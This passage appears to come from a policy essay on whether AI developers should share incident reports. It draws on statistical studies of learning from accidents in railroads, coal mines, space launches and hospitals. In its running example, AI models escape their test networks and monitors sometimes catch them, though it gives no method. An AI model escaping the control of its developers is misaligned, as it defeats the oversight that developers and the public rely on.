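Gal-Or and Ghose are more optimistic because their model includes customers and prices. Two firms sell competing products. They first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then they set prices. Sharing is risky because news of a firm's breaches may leak and drive customers away. It also makes the rival's product more attractive, but this can help the firm that shares, because the rival can then raise its price, which lets the first firm raise its own. This gain outweighs the risk of leaks only at low levels of sharing, so firms share some of their information but never all of it.

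In this model, larger firms gain more from sharing. Firms also usually gain more when their products are close substitutes, because softer price competition then benefits them more. Both conditions describe the leading AI developers fairly well. However, the result holds only if sharing also makes customers more confident in the rival's product. If news of an escaped model made customers wary of every company's agents, the firms would share nothing. Sharing is also less attractive if it lowers a rival's cost per unit, since the rival can then cut its prices. Removing the reporting firm's name should help, because it reduces the damage from a leak and still lets the rival learn.

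The Frontier Model Forum's pilot suggests that the prediction that firms won't share at all is too pessimistic for AI. The Forum states that information shared in the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but it doesn't describe them, and it benefits if the arrangement looks successful. Companies also need to keep these exchanges from turning into agreements on prices. *AI Security Priorities* lists antitrust law, liability and contracts among the legal barriers that still need work.

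### An illustrative comparison

In a hypothetical example, ten incidents happen, and five other developers could learn from each. If we count one lesson each time one of these developers receives a full account of an incident, the maximum is 50 lessons.

| Arrangement | Incidents reported | Other developers reached | Useful detail kept | Lessons passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | 4 | 5 | 100% | 20 |
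| Government-only | 9 | 0 | None passed on | 0 |
| Anonymized case reports | 8 | 5 | 70% | 28 |

Government-only reporting brings in the most reports and teaches the other developers nothing. Suppose the office began to send out a share *p* of its nine reports with the names removed, so that 70% of the useful detail remained. To match public naming, it would need:

9 × 5 × 0.7 × *p* = 20, so *p* ≈ 0.63

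In whole reports, that means six of the nine. The office would have to send out eight of the nine to match the anonymized case reports, and the system would then no longer be government-only.

The ranking of the other two arrangements depends on the guessed numbers. If public naming brought in six reports instead of four, it would pass on 30 lessons and rank first. It would also rank first if anonymizing the reports removed more than half of the useful detail. All incidents count equally in the table, although companies that fear publicity may hold back the most instructive ones. The table also leaves out the benefit of the office using its nine reports to write a rule for every developer, which might prevent more accidents than any number of case reports.

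Some of these quantities could be measured. The office could publish how many reports it receives and how many it turns into warnings, which would give *p* without revealing the reports themselves. Researchers can check, as they have in older industries, whether companies report more once a system protects them. To measure how much useful detail survives anonymization, they could give some engineers the full account and others the anonymized one, then compare how many in each group find the fault in the same test network.

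The total number of incidents is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the unreported ones. It can be estimated if developers and outsiders report separately. If developers report six incidents, outsiders report five, and three appear on both lists, the total is perhaps ten (6 × 5 ÷ 3). But outsiders mostly notice incidents that affect them, and developers are probably more likely to report those too. The lists would then overlap more than they would by chance, which would make the estimate too low.

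The example also doesn't cover what happens after the account arrives. To find out whether companies have fewer accidents after hearing about other companies' accidents, researchers need long accident records, which railroads have and AI developers don't.

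## Accident statistics from railroads, coal mines and space launches

Three studies have used long accident records to test whether organizations become safer after others fail. They cover the largest US freight railroads, US coal mines, and rocket launches worldwide. All three use much the same statistical method, which compares an organization's accidents in one period with its own and others' earlier experience.

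### The learning regression

Nobody can watch a railroad learn. A researcher can only check whether its accidents become rarer or cheaper as experience builds up, and try to rule out other explanations. The usual tool is a regression, which estimates how closely an outcome goes together with each of several factors. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, write out the standard version, which contains an organization's own past successes and failures. Studies of vicarious learning add the experience of other organizations, so a simple form is:

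*yᵢₜ = α + β · Ownᵢₜ₋₁ + γ · Othersᵢₜ₋₁ + η · Xᵢₜ + eᵢₜ*

- *yᵢₜ* is the accident record of organization *i* in year *t*, such as its accident costs per mile.
- *Ownᵢₜ₋₁* is the organization's own experience stock, a running total of its past operations or accidents up to the year before.
- *Othersᵢₜ₋₁* is the same total for all the other organizations in the industry.
- *Xᵢₜ* stands for the controls, which are other things that could affect accidents, such as the organization's size, and *η* measures their effect.
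- *α* is a constant, and *eᵢₜ* is the part of the accident record that the other terms leave unexplained.

If the coefficient *β* is negative, an organization tends to have fewer or cheaper accidents after gaining experience of its own. A negative *γ* means that it tends to have fewer or cheaper accidents after other organizations gain experience, as we would expect from vicarious learning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that accidents cost a railroad 50 cents for every mile its trains run. If each of its own past accidents lowers that cost by 0.5 cents (*β* = −0.5) and each accident at another railroad lowers it by 0.02 cents (*γ* = −0.02), then four of its own accidents would lower the cost by 2 cents, and so would 100 accidents at other railroads. The railroad learns one twenty-fifth as much from an accident elsewhere as from one of its own, but accidents elsewhere do it no damage and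 are much more numerous.

Researchers usually split each stock of experience into operations (or successes) and accidents, because a railroad that has run trains for longer has had more practice as well as more accidents. Without this split in their regressions, they could mistake improvements that came from practice for learning from accidents.

The controls matter especially for *γ*, because the running total of other railroads' accidents rises every year for every railroad. Brakes and track also improve over the years, and rules get stricter, so a regression that leaves out these changes will count their effect as learning from others. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reports that the risk of train accidents fell 70% over 25 years. Presumably much of that fall did not come from railroads learning from one another's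 accidents. Even with good controls, the estimates should be read with some caution, because Bennett and Snyder showed that a common version of the method can show learning in random data.

A simple running total also treats an accident from 20 years ago as if it were as instructive as last month's. Many studies therefore discount old experience:

*Sₜ = λ · Sₜ₋₁ + nₜ*

Here *Sₜ* is the experience stock at the end of year *t*, *nₜ* is the number of new events in that year, and *λ* is the share of the old stock that survives each year. An event from *k* years ago counts for *λᵏ* of its original weight. If an organization retains 70% each year, 49% is left after two years and about 17% after five. Researchers can estimate *λ* by finding the value that best fits the accident record. A discounted stock can fall as well as rise, which makes it easier to distinguish from a steady improvement in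 technology.

Under this formula, an organization that stops having accidents gradually loses what it learned from them. If it had ten accidents a year for a long time, its stock would settle at about 33 (10 ÷ 0.3). After two years without any, the stock would fall to about 16. Other organizations' failures could replenish it, and this may be the main use of vicarious learning for an organization that is already fairly safe.

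Dahlin and colleagues give two possible reasons why old experience loses its effect. New routines may make old lessons irrelevant, or the organization may turn its attention to other goals. The formula doesn't distinguish between these. An occasional reminder would help AI developers who have merely lost interest in an old incident, but it may be of little use to those who have since replaced their models, tools and test networks.

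### Railroads and their targets

*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) studied US Class 1 freight railroads, the largest in the country, from 1975 to 2001. The outcome it measured was accident cost per operating mile. It measured experience as the logarithms of past operations and past accidents. This assumes diminishing returns, since going from 10 to 20 accidents counts as much as going from 100 to 200.

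Cost is a sensible outcome to measure because it gives a serious derailment more weight than a minor bump in a rail yard. But cost also depends on luck. The same broken rail may do little damage under an empty train and a lot under one loaded with chemicals, so a railroad's accident costs can drop for a year even if it has learned nothing.

Baum and Dahlin mainly wanted to know when a railroad learns from its own experience and when it learns from that of other railroads. They expected this to depend on its aspiration level, the performance it regards as good enough. The idea comes from a theory in which firms judge their performance against their own past and against their peers. For example, a railroad that had 4.0 accidents per million miles last year and 3.9 this year is doing fine compared with its own past, but badly compared with peers that average 3.0.

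They found that a railroad whose accident rate was far from its aspiration level benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. This was true of both operating experience and accidents. One way to express the finding is to let the two coefficients in the regression change with *D*, the distance between the railroad's accident rate and its aspiration level:

*β = β₀ + β₁ · D*

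*γ = γ₀ + γ₁ · D*

The finding then means that *β₁* is positive and *γ₁* is negative. To use invented numbers, a railroad exactly at its target might have *β* = −5 and *γ* = −1, so its own experience helps it five times as much as the same amount of experience elsewhere. At a distance of 2 from the target, both might be −3.

Baum and Dahlin explain that a railroad close to its target refines what it already does, while one far from its target searches more widely. The original finding concerns distance in either direction, so it includes railroads that did much better than they had aimed to. The explanation is easier to believe for railroads with too many accidents, which have good reason to doubt their own methods. Dahlin and colleagues describe the result mainly in terms of these railroads, saying that those with more accidents than their peers learn from those peers.

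If AI developers behave similarly, a developer that considers its safety record normal may pay little attention to other developers' incidents even when it can read about them. The second developer in the running example could easily consider its record normal, because no model has found the gap in its network yet.

Government-only reporting could also keep developers from comparing their incident rates with their peers'. Suppose a developer has always had three escapes a year, while the others average one. If it can't see their rates, it can compare itself only with its own past, and nothing seems wrong. An aggregated summary could correct this impression if it gave the number of developers as well as the number of incidents.

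Railroads could make this comparison because they had to report their accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration, which published the data. Its *Accident Incident Bulletin Number 157* (1989), which covers 1988, has a chapter summarizing accidents by railroad, so a manager could look up a competitor's record. The bulletin also relates accidents to speed and type of track, and breaks down the causes of each type of accident. The reporting rules changed so much at the start of 1975 that earlier and later figures are hard to compare, which may be why Baum and Dahlin begin in 1975.

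Railroads could often learn much more about serious accidents, because the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The board's Chapman told Congress that it must investigate any railroad accident that kills someone, causes substantial property damage or involves a passenger train. The board had only 15 railroad investigators then, so the many smaller accidents presumably got far less scrutiny.

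A railroad could therefore find out how often its competitors had accidents and why the worst ones happened. It could learn by reading the reports itself or by following recommendations and rules based on them. *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study of the same industry and years, found that much of what railroads learned from others' accidents came through outside agencies' recommendations and rules.

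### Coal mines and how fast they forget

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. He found that experiencing a disaster, or observing one at another organization, helped organizations prevent later ones. They also seemed to learn differently from disasters than from minor accidents.

The percentages that people quote from this study come from a news release by BYU (Brigham Young University), where Madsen taught. The paper's abstract supports the general findings but contains no percentages, so it is best to treat them as approximate. According to the release, the data covered 938 fatal incidents and 20,864 mines, and the risk of a fatal accident changed as follows:

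| Earlier event | Change in a mine's risk of a fatal accident | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% lower | Two years, then faded; gone about five years after the accident |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% lower | One year |
| Fatal accident at another US mine | About 2.5% to 3% lower | Still present after two years, stronger after three or four, then tapered off |

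In the fuller account, the 85% reduction in the first row holds for only two years. The opening summary of the release gives only an 85% reduction that "is gone after five years", which a reader might take to mean that the mine stays 85% safer for most of that time.

The 85% reduction is probably also estimated from a small number of accidents. Madsen estimated that any given mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years. At that rate, 938 fatal accidents would normally be followed by only seven or eight more at the same mines within two years (938 × 2 ÷ 250 ≈ 7.5), and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines that have had a fatal accident are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the real numbers may well be higher. Even so, a few more or fewer deaths could change the estimate considerably. A mine may also work fewer shifts after a death, which would lower its risk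 even if nobody learned anything, so the analysis has to allow for hours worked.

A fatal accident reduces risk by a much smaller percentage at other mines than at the mine where it happened, but the smaller reduction applies to every other mine in the country. US coal mines had about 39 fatal accidents a year over the period (938 ÷ 24), so a reduction of 2.5% to 3% would prevent about one a year nationwide. At the mine where the accident happened, an 85% reduction in a risk of 0.4% would prevent about 0.003 accidents a year. By this rough calculation, most of the accidents prevented would have been at other mines.

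However, we can't simply add up these small percentages. If each of 39 accidents a year cut every mine's risk by 2.5%, and the reductions multiplied, a single year's accidents would cut the risk by 63% (1 − 0.975³⁹). Either mines learn an enormous amount from one another or, more plausibly, each accident has less effect when there are many others. The comparison is also between mines rather than companies, so some of the apparent learning from others could come from companies that improve safety at their other mines after an accident at one.

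The timing suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. Under the decay formula, an accident's effect is strongest at the start and weakens every year, but the effect of a fatal accident at another mine grew stronger after three or four years. The release suggests that heightened regulation was the likely reason. A delay would be expected if regulators passed on part of the lesson, because new rules take time to write and enforce.

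Madsen was surprised that a mine was as unsafe four or five years after a fatal accident as it had been before. He suggested staff turnover as a reason, since 37% of mining employees left each year. If employees leave at random, about 40% of those employed at the time of the accident remain after two years and only about 10% after five (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10). This fits the fading of the safety improvement fairly well, although Madsen couldn't tell from his data why mines became safer or why the improvement faded. An AI developer whose engineers move between companies could lose a lesson in the same way. But an engineer who moves may take the lesson to the new employer, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents it.

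Madsen thought that a death serves as a "wake-up call" that reminds people to pay attention to safety procedures they already have. If so, miners elsewhere could learn from hearing that someone had died, even if they knew little about what had gone wrong. This requires less information than the second AI developer would need to find the gap in its network. A headline, or perhaps a count in an annual summary, might be enough to remind a developer to check its agents' permissions, but it wouldn't help with a flaw that none of the developer's existing procedures cover.

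Mines learned much less from minor accidents. If the effects of minor accidents multiplied, a mine would need about 26 of them in a year to match the 85% reduction from one fatal accident (0.93²⁶ ≈ 0.15). The release gives no figure for minor accidents at other mines, but those mines probably gained little, since even the mine that had the accident lost the benefit within a year. Systems that collect large numbers of near misses may likewise produce little lasting learning. Madsen recommended learning more from minor accidents and focusing investigations on what happened rather than on whom to punish.

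Mine operators could easily find out about deaths at other mines. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *2006 Fatalgrams and Fatal Investigation Reports Coal Mines* (2006), a public web page of the federal mine regulator, lists the year's deaths one by one, with 47 by December 20. The first entry is an explosion that killed 12 people underground in West Virginia on January 2, and it names the company. The regulator also turned its investigations of fatal accidents into slide shows and encouraged readers to share them with supervisors and miners to help prevent similar accidents.

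The severity and distance of an accident probably matter too. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, an economics working paper, found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80%, while productivity fell by 11%. The drop in accident rates is far larger than 2.5% to 3%, but some of it may have come from miners working more slowly rather than knowing more.

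### Space launches and the value of failure

Launches are easy to classify as successes or failures because a rocket either puts its payload into orbit or it doesn't. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined launches by government space programs and commercial satellite companies. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary in the management magazine *strategy+business*, the data covered more than 4,600 launches by nine countries from 1957 to 2004. Of these, 426 failed, or about 9%.

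Because each launch has only two possible results, Madsen and Desai used a logistic regression. It has the same kind of right-hand side as the equation above, but the outcome is the logarithm of the odds of failure:

*ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β · (past successes) + γ · (past failures) + controls*

Here *p* is the probability that the next launch fails, and both stocks belong to the launching organization, so *γ* no longer refers to other organizations. If *γ* were −0.05, for example, each past failure would multiply the odds of another by about 0.95. Ten failures would lower an organization's risk from 9% to a little under 6%.

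Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail later than those with no failures on record. But a large program that has launched hundreds of rockets will have had plenty of practice as well as some failures, while an organization about to make its first launch has no failures on record and an untested rocket. The regression therefore also counts successes, to try to separate the effect of failure from that of practice. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports little significant learning from success, but allows that it might occur in other settings.

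They also estimated how fast each kind of knowledge wears off. Organizations retained 89% of what they learned from failures after one year, but only 34% of what they learned from successes. If the same share survives every year, the difference soon becomes very large:

| Time since the event | From failures (89% a year) | From successes (34% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 89% | 34% |
| Two years | 79% | 12% |
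| Five years | 56% | 0.5% |

Launch organizations seem to have retained lessons from their failures longer than coal mines did. One possible reason is that, as strategy+business points out, they documented the causes of failed launches. Engineers who join later can read those records, and a redesigned part stays in use after its designer leaves. A reminder to be careful underground depends much more on the people who heard it. The two industries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that written lessons last longer, but it suggests that an AI developer should turn an incident into something durable, such as an automatic check that runs whenever someone sets up a test network.

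An organization may learn little even from its own near misses. In 2002, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. The following year, foam loss destroyed Columbia and killed its seven crew members. Investigators then conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA had already known about the 2002 foam loss. It failed to learn from it because it mistook a near miss for a success, not because of secrecy. An AI developer could make the same mistake if a monitor happened to stop a model from escaping.

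The launch study provides less evidence about learning from others. Dahlin and colleagues list it among the studies that separate an organization's own experience from that of others, but its main results, including the rates of forgetting, all concern an organization's own launches. They don't show how much one space program learned from another's failures, or how long it retained what it learned.

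Space programs knew that others had failed. The University of Colorado Denver describes launch failures as "high profile and hard to conceal", and researchers have compiled lists of them going back to the first satellites. *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures* counts 4,517 successes and 419 failures worldwide. Madsen and Desai found slightly more failures in a shorter period, so researchers evidently don't all define failure the same way.

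Knowing why a rocket failed is much more useful than knowing only that it failed. An observer in another country might see that a satellite never reached orbit but not know whether an engine, a valve or the guidance software failed. In terms of the four levels of visibility, the company's or country's name would be public, but the useful part of the case report might not be. Anonymized reports about AI incidents would instead give the cause and withhold the name.

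### Learning from failures that nobody hid

In all three industries, organizations could find out about one another's failures. The studies therefore can't show how much they would have learned if only a government office had known. To measure that, a researcher would have to divide other organizations' failures into two stocks and replace the term *γ · Others* with:

*γᵥ · Visible + γₕ · Hidden*

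*Visible* counts failures that the rest of the industry could read about, and *Hidden* counts those that only the government knew about. Making a public report government-only moves the failure from *Visible* to *Hidden*. The loss of learning depends on the difference between *γᵥ* and *γₕ*. If other companies learn only by reading about failures themselves, *γₕ* is zero and all the learning from that report is lost. If the government turns confidential reports into good rules and warnings, *γₕ* might be almost as large as *γᵥ*, and little learning would be lost. None of the three studies estimates *γₕ*.

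Such a study is difficult because failures hidden from the industry are usually hidden from researchers too. A government office could let researchers use its confidential files, perhaps after some years. A study of AI incidents would also have very few cases. Madsen and Desai had data on 426 failed launches, while Lemieux and Abouzeid could find only 18 public AI incidents to code.

The closest available evidence compares accidents that got more attention with accidents that got less. Dahlin and colleagues report that accidents with more press coverage led to larger safety improvements, and that railroads, for example, responded by installing new track. They suggest that more coverage makes information about causes and remedies easier to find and puts the company's reputation at stake. Government-only reporting would weaken both effects. But newspapers tend to cover the worst accidents,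 which organizations would probably take more seriously anyway. And an accident that no newspaper mentioned could still be in a public file, so the comparison is with less visible accidents rather than hidden ones.

Confidentiality could also matter more for AI than it would have for these industries. A company can't easily hide a mine explosion or a train wreck from the people nearby, so competitors would have heard about most of the worst accidents even without a reporting law. But outsiders may not notice when an AI agent leaves its test network. If the developer reports it only to the government, competitors may have no way to find out.

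This applies even more to near misses. Dahlin and colleagues point out that organizations can learn from others' near misses only if someone records them or they are easy to observe. The same review describes a study by Kim and Miner (2007), which found that banks learned more from other banks that had nearly failed than from those that did fail. People forgot the failed banks after they disappeared, but other banks could still see what had gone wrong at the recovered banks and what had fixed it. An AI developer that stops a model from escaping could also show others what went wrong and what fixed it, but a confidential report gives that information only to the government.

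## Later tests: is the learning real, and who carries the lesson?

Accident records suggest that organizations become safer after failures, both their own and those of other organizations. Researchers who study organizations from the inside tend to see much less learning. Bennett and Snyder cite Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organizations' failures deserved blame. The executives usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organizations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. As a result, many failures went unreported. Tucker and Edmondson found that hospitals weren't learning from the errors their nurses encountered every day.

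Bennett and Snyder suspected that part of this disagreement came from the statistics. If they are right, some of the apparent learning in the accident records may not be real.

### How random data can look like learning

The regression they criticize uses an organization's running totals of past successes and past failures to predict whether its next attempt will fail. To see what can go wrong, suppose a company has a one-in-four chance of failing at each attempt and never learns. In 12 attempts, it happens to fail at the 4th, 11th and 12th.

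| Attempts | Past failures | Past successes | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | Rising from 0 to 3 | Three successes, then a failure |
| 5 to 11 | 1 | Rising from 3 to 9 | Six successes, then a failure |
| 12 | 2 | 9 | A failure |

A failure always ends its row, because it raises the count of past failures for the next attempt. The failed attempt therefore has the most past successes in its row. A line fitted through the first or second row slopes upward, as though each success made the next failure more likely. A formula based on that slope predicts too much risk for the six successes in the second row, and it can lower that prediction only through the number of past failures.

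The company failed once in the first six of these 12 attempts and twice in the last six. Yet an ordinary regression on the 12 attempts shows each past success raising the risk of failure by 11 percentage points and each past failure lowering it by 26, which makes the company seem to have learned a great deal from failing.

Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope effect, and they found it in much longer series too. In one simulation of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure, the regression estimated that each past failure lowered the risk by 3.1 percentage points. This estimate was statistically significant, even though it was about three times the entire risk.

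The same regression also makes chance results look significant too often. The usual tests assume that the effect of a chance event eventually fades, but a running total keeps every past event. Econometricians call this the unit root problem. With no learning in the data, about 5% of results should pass the usual threshold for significance, but in Bennett and Snyder's simulations, closer to half did. Replacing the count of successes with a count of all attempts didn't help, since the successes are the attempts minus the failures.

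### A corrected test on liver transplants

Their remedy is to count only failures, and only those in a recent window of fixed length:

*Failureₜ = α + β · (failures among the last n attempts) + controls + eₜ*

The count in the window can't grow without limit as a running total does, and leaving out the running total of successes removes the induced slope. Bennett and Snyder tested this version on simulated data with a window of five attempts. The test detected no learning, on average, when there was none. It also detected the effect when each recent failure lowered a 10% risk by one percentage point.

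Bennett and Snyder then compared the two methods on US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. This happened in about 1.1% of 111,719 transplants. The standard regression, run on the 99 centers that opened during the period, showed strong learning, with each past death seeming to lower the risk by about 0.18 percentage points. But when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, which contain no learning, the apparent benefit was about 0.35 points, roughly twice as large.

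The corrected method gave no direct evidence of learning. After a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient's risk of dying at the same center rose by 0.74 percentage points to about 1.8%, though the true risk could have been anywhere from 1% to 2.5%. Deaths further back among the previous ten transplants had no clear relationship with the current patient's risk.

This test could easily miss slow learning. The hospitals averaged about nine days between transplants, so ten transplants cover roughly three months. If a hospital investigated a death and changed its procedures half a year later, the test wouldn't detect the improvement. The test also didn't cover learning from deaths at other hospitals. Bennett and Snyder say that researchers should read the standard regression with caution, but that their results don't rule out learning from failure.

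### Which earlier findings are in doubt

Bennett and Snyder list the railroad and launch studies among those that used similar regressions, but they didn't rerun either. Madsen and Desai's launch study seems more likely to be affected, because it found that organizations learned from failures and hardly at all from successes, which is close to what the regression produces from random data. But it also gave older launches less weight, which may have reduced the problem. Baum and Dahlin's railroad study differs more from the simulated case, because it measured accident costs and took logarithms of the running totals. Bennett and Snyder acknowledge that such changes can weaken or eliminate the induced slope.

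The flaw doesn't determine every result, either. Staats and Gino used the same kind of regression on heart surgeons and found almost the opposite pattern, in which surgeons learned from their successes rather than their failures.

Madsen's coal-mine study isn't on the list, and its results by time since an accident are closer to the recommended window. It found that a fatal accident cut the risk of another at the same mine by about 85% for two years. But *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, which covers underground mines from 2000 to 2014, found no significant change in severe accidents after a death at the same mine, while less severe accidents fell by 14%. The two studies cover different years and define accidents differently, so they don't contradict each other outright, but the second makes the 85% figure less certain.

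Estimates of learning from other organizations are less affected by the induced slope. It arises because an organization's own failure both ends a row in the data and adds to the count of its past failures. Failures at other organizations add to a separate count, whatever happens at the first organization. The unit root problem remains, though, because each failure also stays permanently in the running total for other organizations.

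The closest thing to a reply is Park's (2023) *Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare*, which covers 307 heart surgeons and 177,574 bypass operations in California. Park argues that giving older failures less weight eases the unit root problem, and a statistical test found no sign of the problem in the data.

Park's answer to the problem of the induced slope is weaker. Park counted a surgeon's patient deaths at one hospital but operations at all hospitals, to avoid putting successes and failures from the same place into one regression. But if a surgeon works at only one hospital, the regression still includes a count of failures and a count of all attempts, the combination that gave misleading results in the simulations.

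*Giving up learning from failures?* (Lee and Park, 2024, *Strategic Management Journal*) reports that surgeons had better results after other surgeons at the same hospital had lost patients, a relationship that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. Surgeons also improved after their own patients' deaths, but only up to a point, after which their results got worse. The finding about other surgeons is an encouraging sign that people can learn from others' failures, although colleagues in one hospital can talk to each other without any reporting system.

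In 2026, the journal Strategy Science gave Bennett and Snyder its best paper award. The award committee thought qualitative studies were more informative than large-sample studies that didn't use the suggested remedies. This judgment may be too harsh on studies of learning from others, but it is a good reason not to rely on any single coefficient from them.

### Bad luck and industry-wide change

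Even with a perfect regression formula, researchers can mistake luck for learning. Suppose a company averages four accidents a year, with some variation by chance. After a year with eight, it will probably have about four the next year, and researchers could wrongly credit the improvement to lessons learned. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Regression to the mean can have a large effect where accidents are rare. *Airline Safety* compared the accident records of the 18 main US airlines and found that they differed by less than chance alone would produce. The airline with the worst record was probably just unlucky, and its record would probably have improved whatever it did. The same would be true of an AI developer that had three incidents in a year when its competitors each had one.

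Regression to the mean mostly inflates estimates of how much organizations learn from their own failures, since an explosion at one mine doesn't imply that some other mine has just had an unlucky year. But it might also help explain Baum and Dahlin's finding that railroads far from their safety targets gained more from other railroads' experience. A railroad with unusually many accidents tends to have fewer later, and that drop could show up in a statistical model as an effect of other railroads' experience, which has grown in the meantime.

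Industry-wide change is a bigger threat to estimates of learning from others. For example, the death rate in US coal mines fell by about 96% between 1900 and 2013.

The standard fix is to give each year its own constant in the regression, which absorbs whatever changed for all railroads at once. But with those constants, simple running totals can't separate the effect of a railroad's own accidents from the effect of accidents elsewhere. Suppose the industry has had 1,000 accidents. If one railroad had 50 of them, 950 happened elsewhere, and if another had 80, 920 happened elsewhere. If the second railroad is safer, the reason could be its 30 extra accidents or the 30 fewer at other railroads. Researchers can get around this with logarithms, or by weighting some accidents more than others, but then the answer depends partly on those choices.

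*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* looks at what happened in other mines in the same state in the two years after a disaster, instead of using running totals. It covers five disasters, each with at least five deaths, and allows for each mine's usual safety and for changes that affected mines everywhere in the same quarter. Mines in the state had mostly not been unusually unsafe before the disaster, which makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation for any later improvement.

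In the second year after a disaster, the rate of less severe accidents at the other mines fell by 18% and the rate of deaths by 80%. This is probably the best statistical evidence that organizations become safer after others fail, but it comes from only five disasters in four states, and the 80% must be based on a small number of deaths. The number of managers in the state's coal industry also rose by 41%, so some of the improvement presumably came from extra supervision, which a mine can add without learning anything new about explosions.

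### Who passes the lesson on

If organizations do learn from others, they could be following the news themselves or following someone else's instructions. The difference matters for government-only reporting, which cuts off the news but still lets the government give instructions.

Dahlin and Baum tested this on US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They distinguish four ways a failure can lead to an improvement, and government-only reporting would affect each differently.

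| Route | Under government-only reporting |
|---|---|
| A company analyses its own accidents | Unaffected |
| A company imitates what others did after their accidents | Closed, unless those companies publish something themselves |
| A company adopts recommendations from an outside agency's investigation of a particular accident | Open only if the agency investigates and can send out its recommendations |
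| A regulator intervenes because of patterns across many accidents | Open, if the regulator analyses the reports and acts |

Dahlin and Baum found that railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own, and that this learning from others happened through recommendations and regulatory interventions. The railroads also learned more from outside agencies' recommendations than from those agencies' analyses. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

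The last of these findings comes from a mediation analysis, which measures how much of a relationship disappears once the researcher accounts for an intermediate step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each accident at another railroad lowers a railroad's accident costs by 0.02 cents per mile. If the figure drops to 0.005 cents after the regression includes recommendations and rules, then three quarters of the benefit passed through them. The conclusion depends on how well the intermediate step is measured. Recommendations and rules accumulate over time, as do better brakes and track, so the problem of industry-wide change remains. Agencies also investigate the worst accidents most thoroughly, and a railroad might have taken those seriously without any recommendation.

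Airlines are a second test case because they answer to different governments. *No Firm Is an Island*, by Madsen and Desai, who also wrote the launch study, examined large airlines worldwide from 1981 to 2011. It found that industry-wide oversight bodies were a major driver of improvement, and that the strength and activity of their monitoring influenced how fast airlines learned from failure. Airlines under strong and weak regulators can hear of the same crash, so if news were all that mattered, a stronger regulator should make little difference. But countries with strong regulators may differ in other ways, such as how much their airlines can spend on training and new aircraft, and the study's results depend on separating these influences from the regulator's.

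The history of US mining law is consistent with this. Congress passed major safety acts in 1952, 1969 and 1977, each after a disaster that had killed dozens of miners or more. Mine owners who had ignored a disaster at someone else's mine still had to obey the law that followed. But the coal-mining study found that the 2006 act had no measurable effect on severe accidents.

Its findings about disasters also suggest that lessons don't always spread through regulators. After a disaster, deaths and injuries fell at other mines in the same state, but federal inspectors did not step up their scrutiny of those mines. The authors point instead to public outrage and people's changed sense of the danger. Google searches for "mining accident" rose most in the states where the disasters happened. After a single death, inspections of the mine did increase, but severe accidents there did not clearly fall.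 At least in these cases, publicity seems to have improved safety more than inspections did, and government-only reporting would have removed that publicity.

### Could a regulator replace open reports?

The railroad evidence gives supporters of confidentiality their best argument so far. Railroads could look up one another's accident records, but they still learned from others mainly through recommendations and rules. If AI developers would do the same, they may not need to read one another's incident reports, as long as a competent office reads them and tells every developer what to fix. The second developer in the running example would need an instruction to close a particular gap in a particular supplier's network, but not the story of the first developer's escape.

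But none of this evidence comes from a regulator working in secret. The railroad regulator still publishes its accident statistics, which the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) cites in a brief against a proposed rail safety law. The coal-mining study uses accident, inspection and violation records downloaded from the mine regulator's website. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its recommendations alongside the accidents that prompted them, as in its *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*.

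Airline accidents are public too, although the analysis often isn't. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, 43% of investigations into accidents between 2018 and 2023 had not led to a published final report. This might allow a better test than any of the existing studies. If regulators can pass on lessons without published reports, airlines should improve about as much after accidents with no published report as after other accidents, as long as their regulators saw the findings. A much smaller improvement would mean that publication itself helps airlines learn. Researchers would have to account for differences in the countries and types of accident that go without a final report.

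Open reports may have helped the recommendations work. An engineer who can read how a missing check led to a derailment has a better reason to add the check than one who is only told to add it. In the invented example, government-only reporting would lose the quarter of the benefit that railroads got directly. If railroads still followed the recommendations just as often, three quarters of the original benefit would remain. If they followed only half as many because they couldn't see the cases behind them, a little over a third would remain (0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375).

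Understanding the case probably matters more for AI than it did for railroads. Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence for learning from failure comes from settings where failures are uncommon and their causes fairly clear. A model's escape can have several causes at once, so the remedy may be less obvious than it is for a worn rail.

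Open records also let outsiders see when the regulator does nothing. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) investigated US rail safety and found a cycle of industry opposition, inaction by the Federal Railroad Administration, retreat by Congress, and tragedy. In one case from 1980, a train carrying vinyl chloride derailed in Kentucky, injuring four crew members and forcing about 6,500 people to evacuate. Investigators partly blamed badly worn rail, one of a group of track defects that still contribute to about a quarter of rail accidents. The authorities had learned of the problem decades earlier, and the journalists could show that too little had changed since. The inaction would have been much harder to find if the reports had been confidential.

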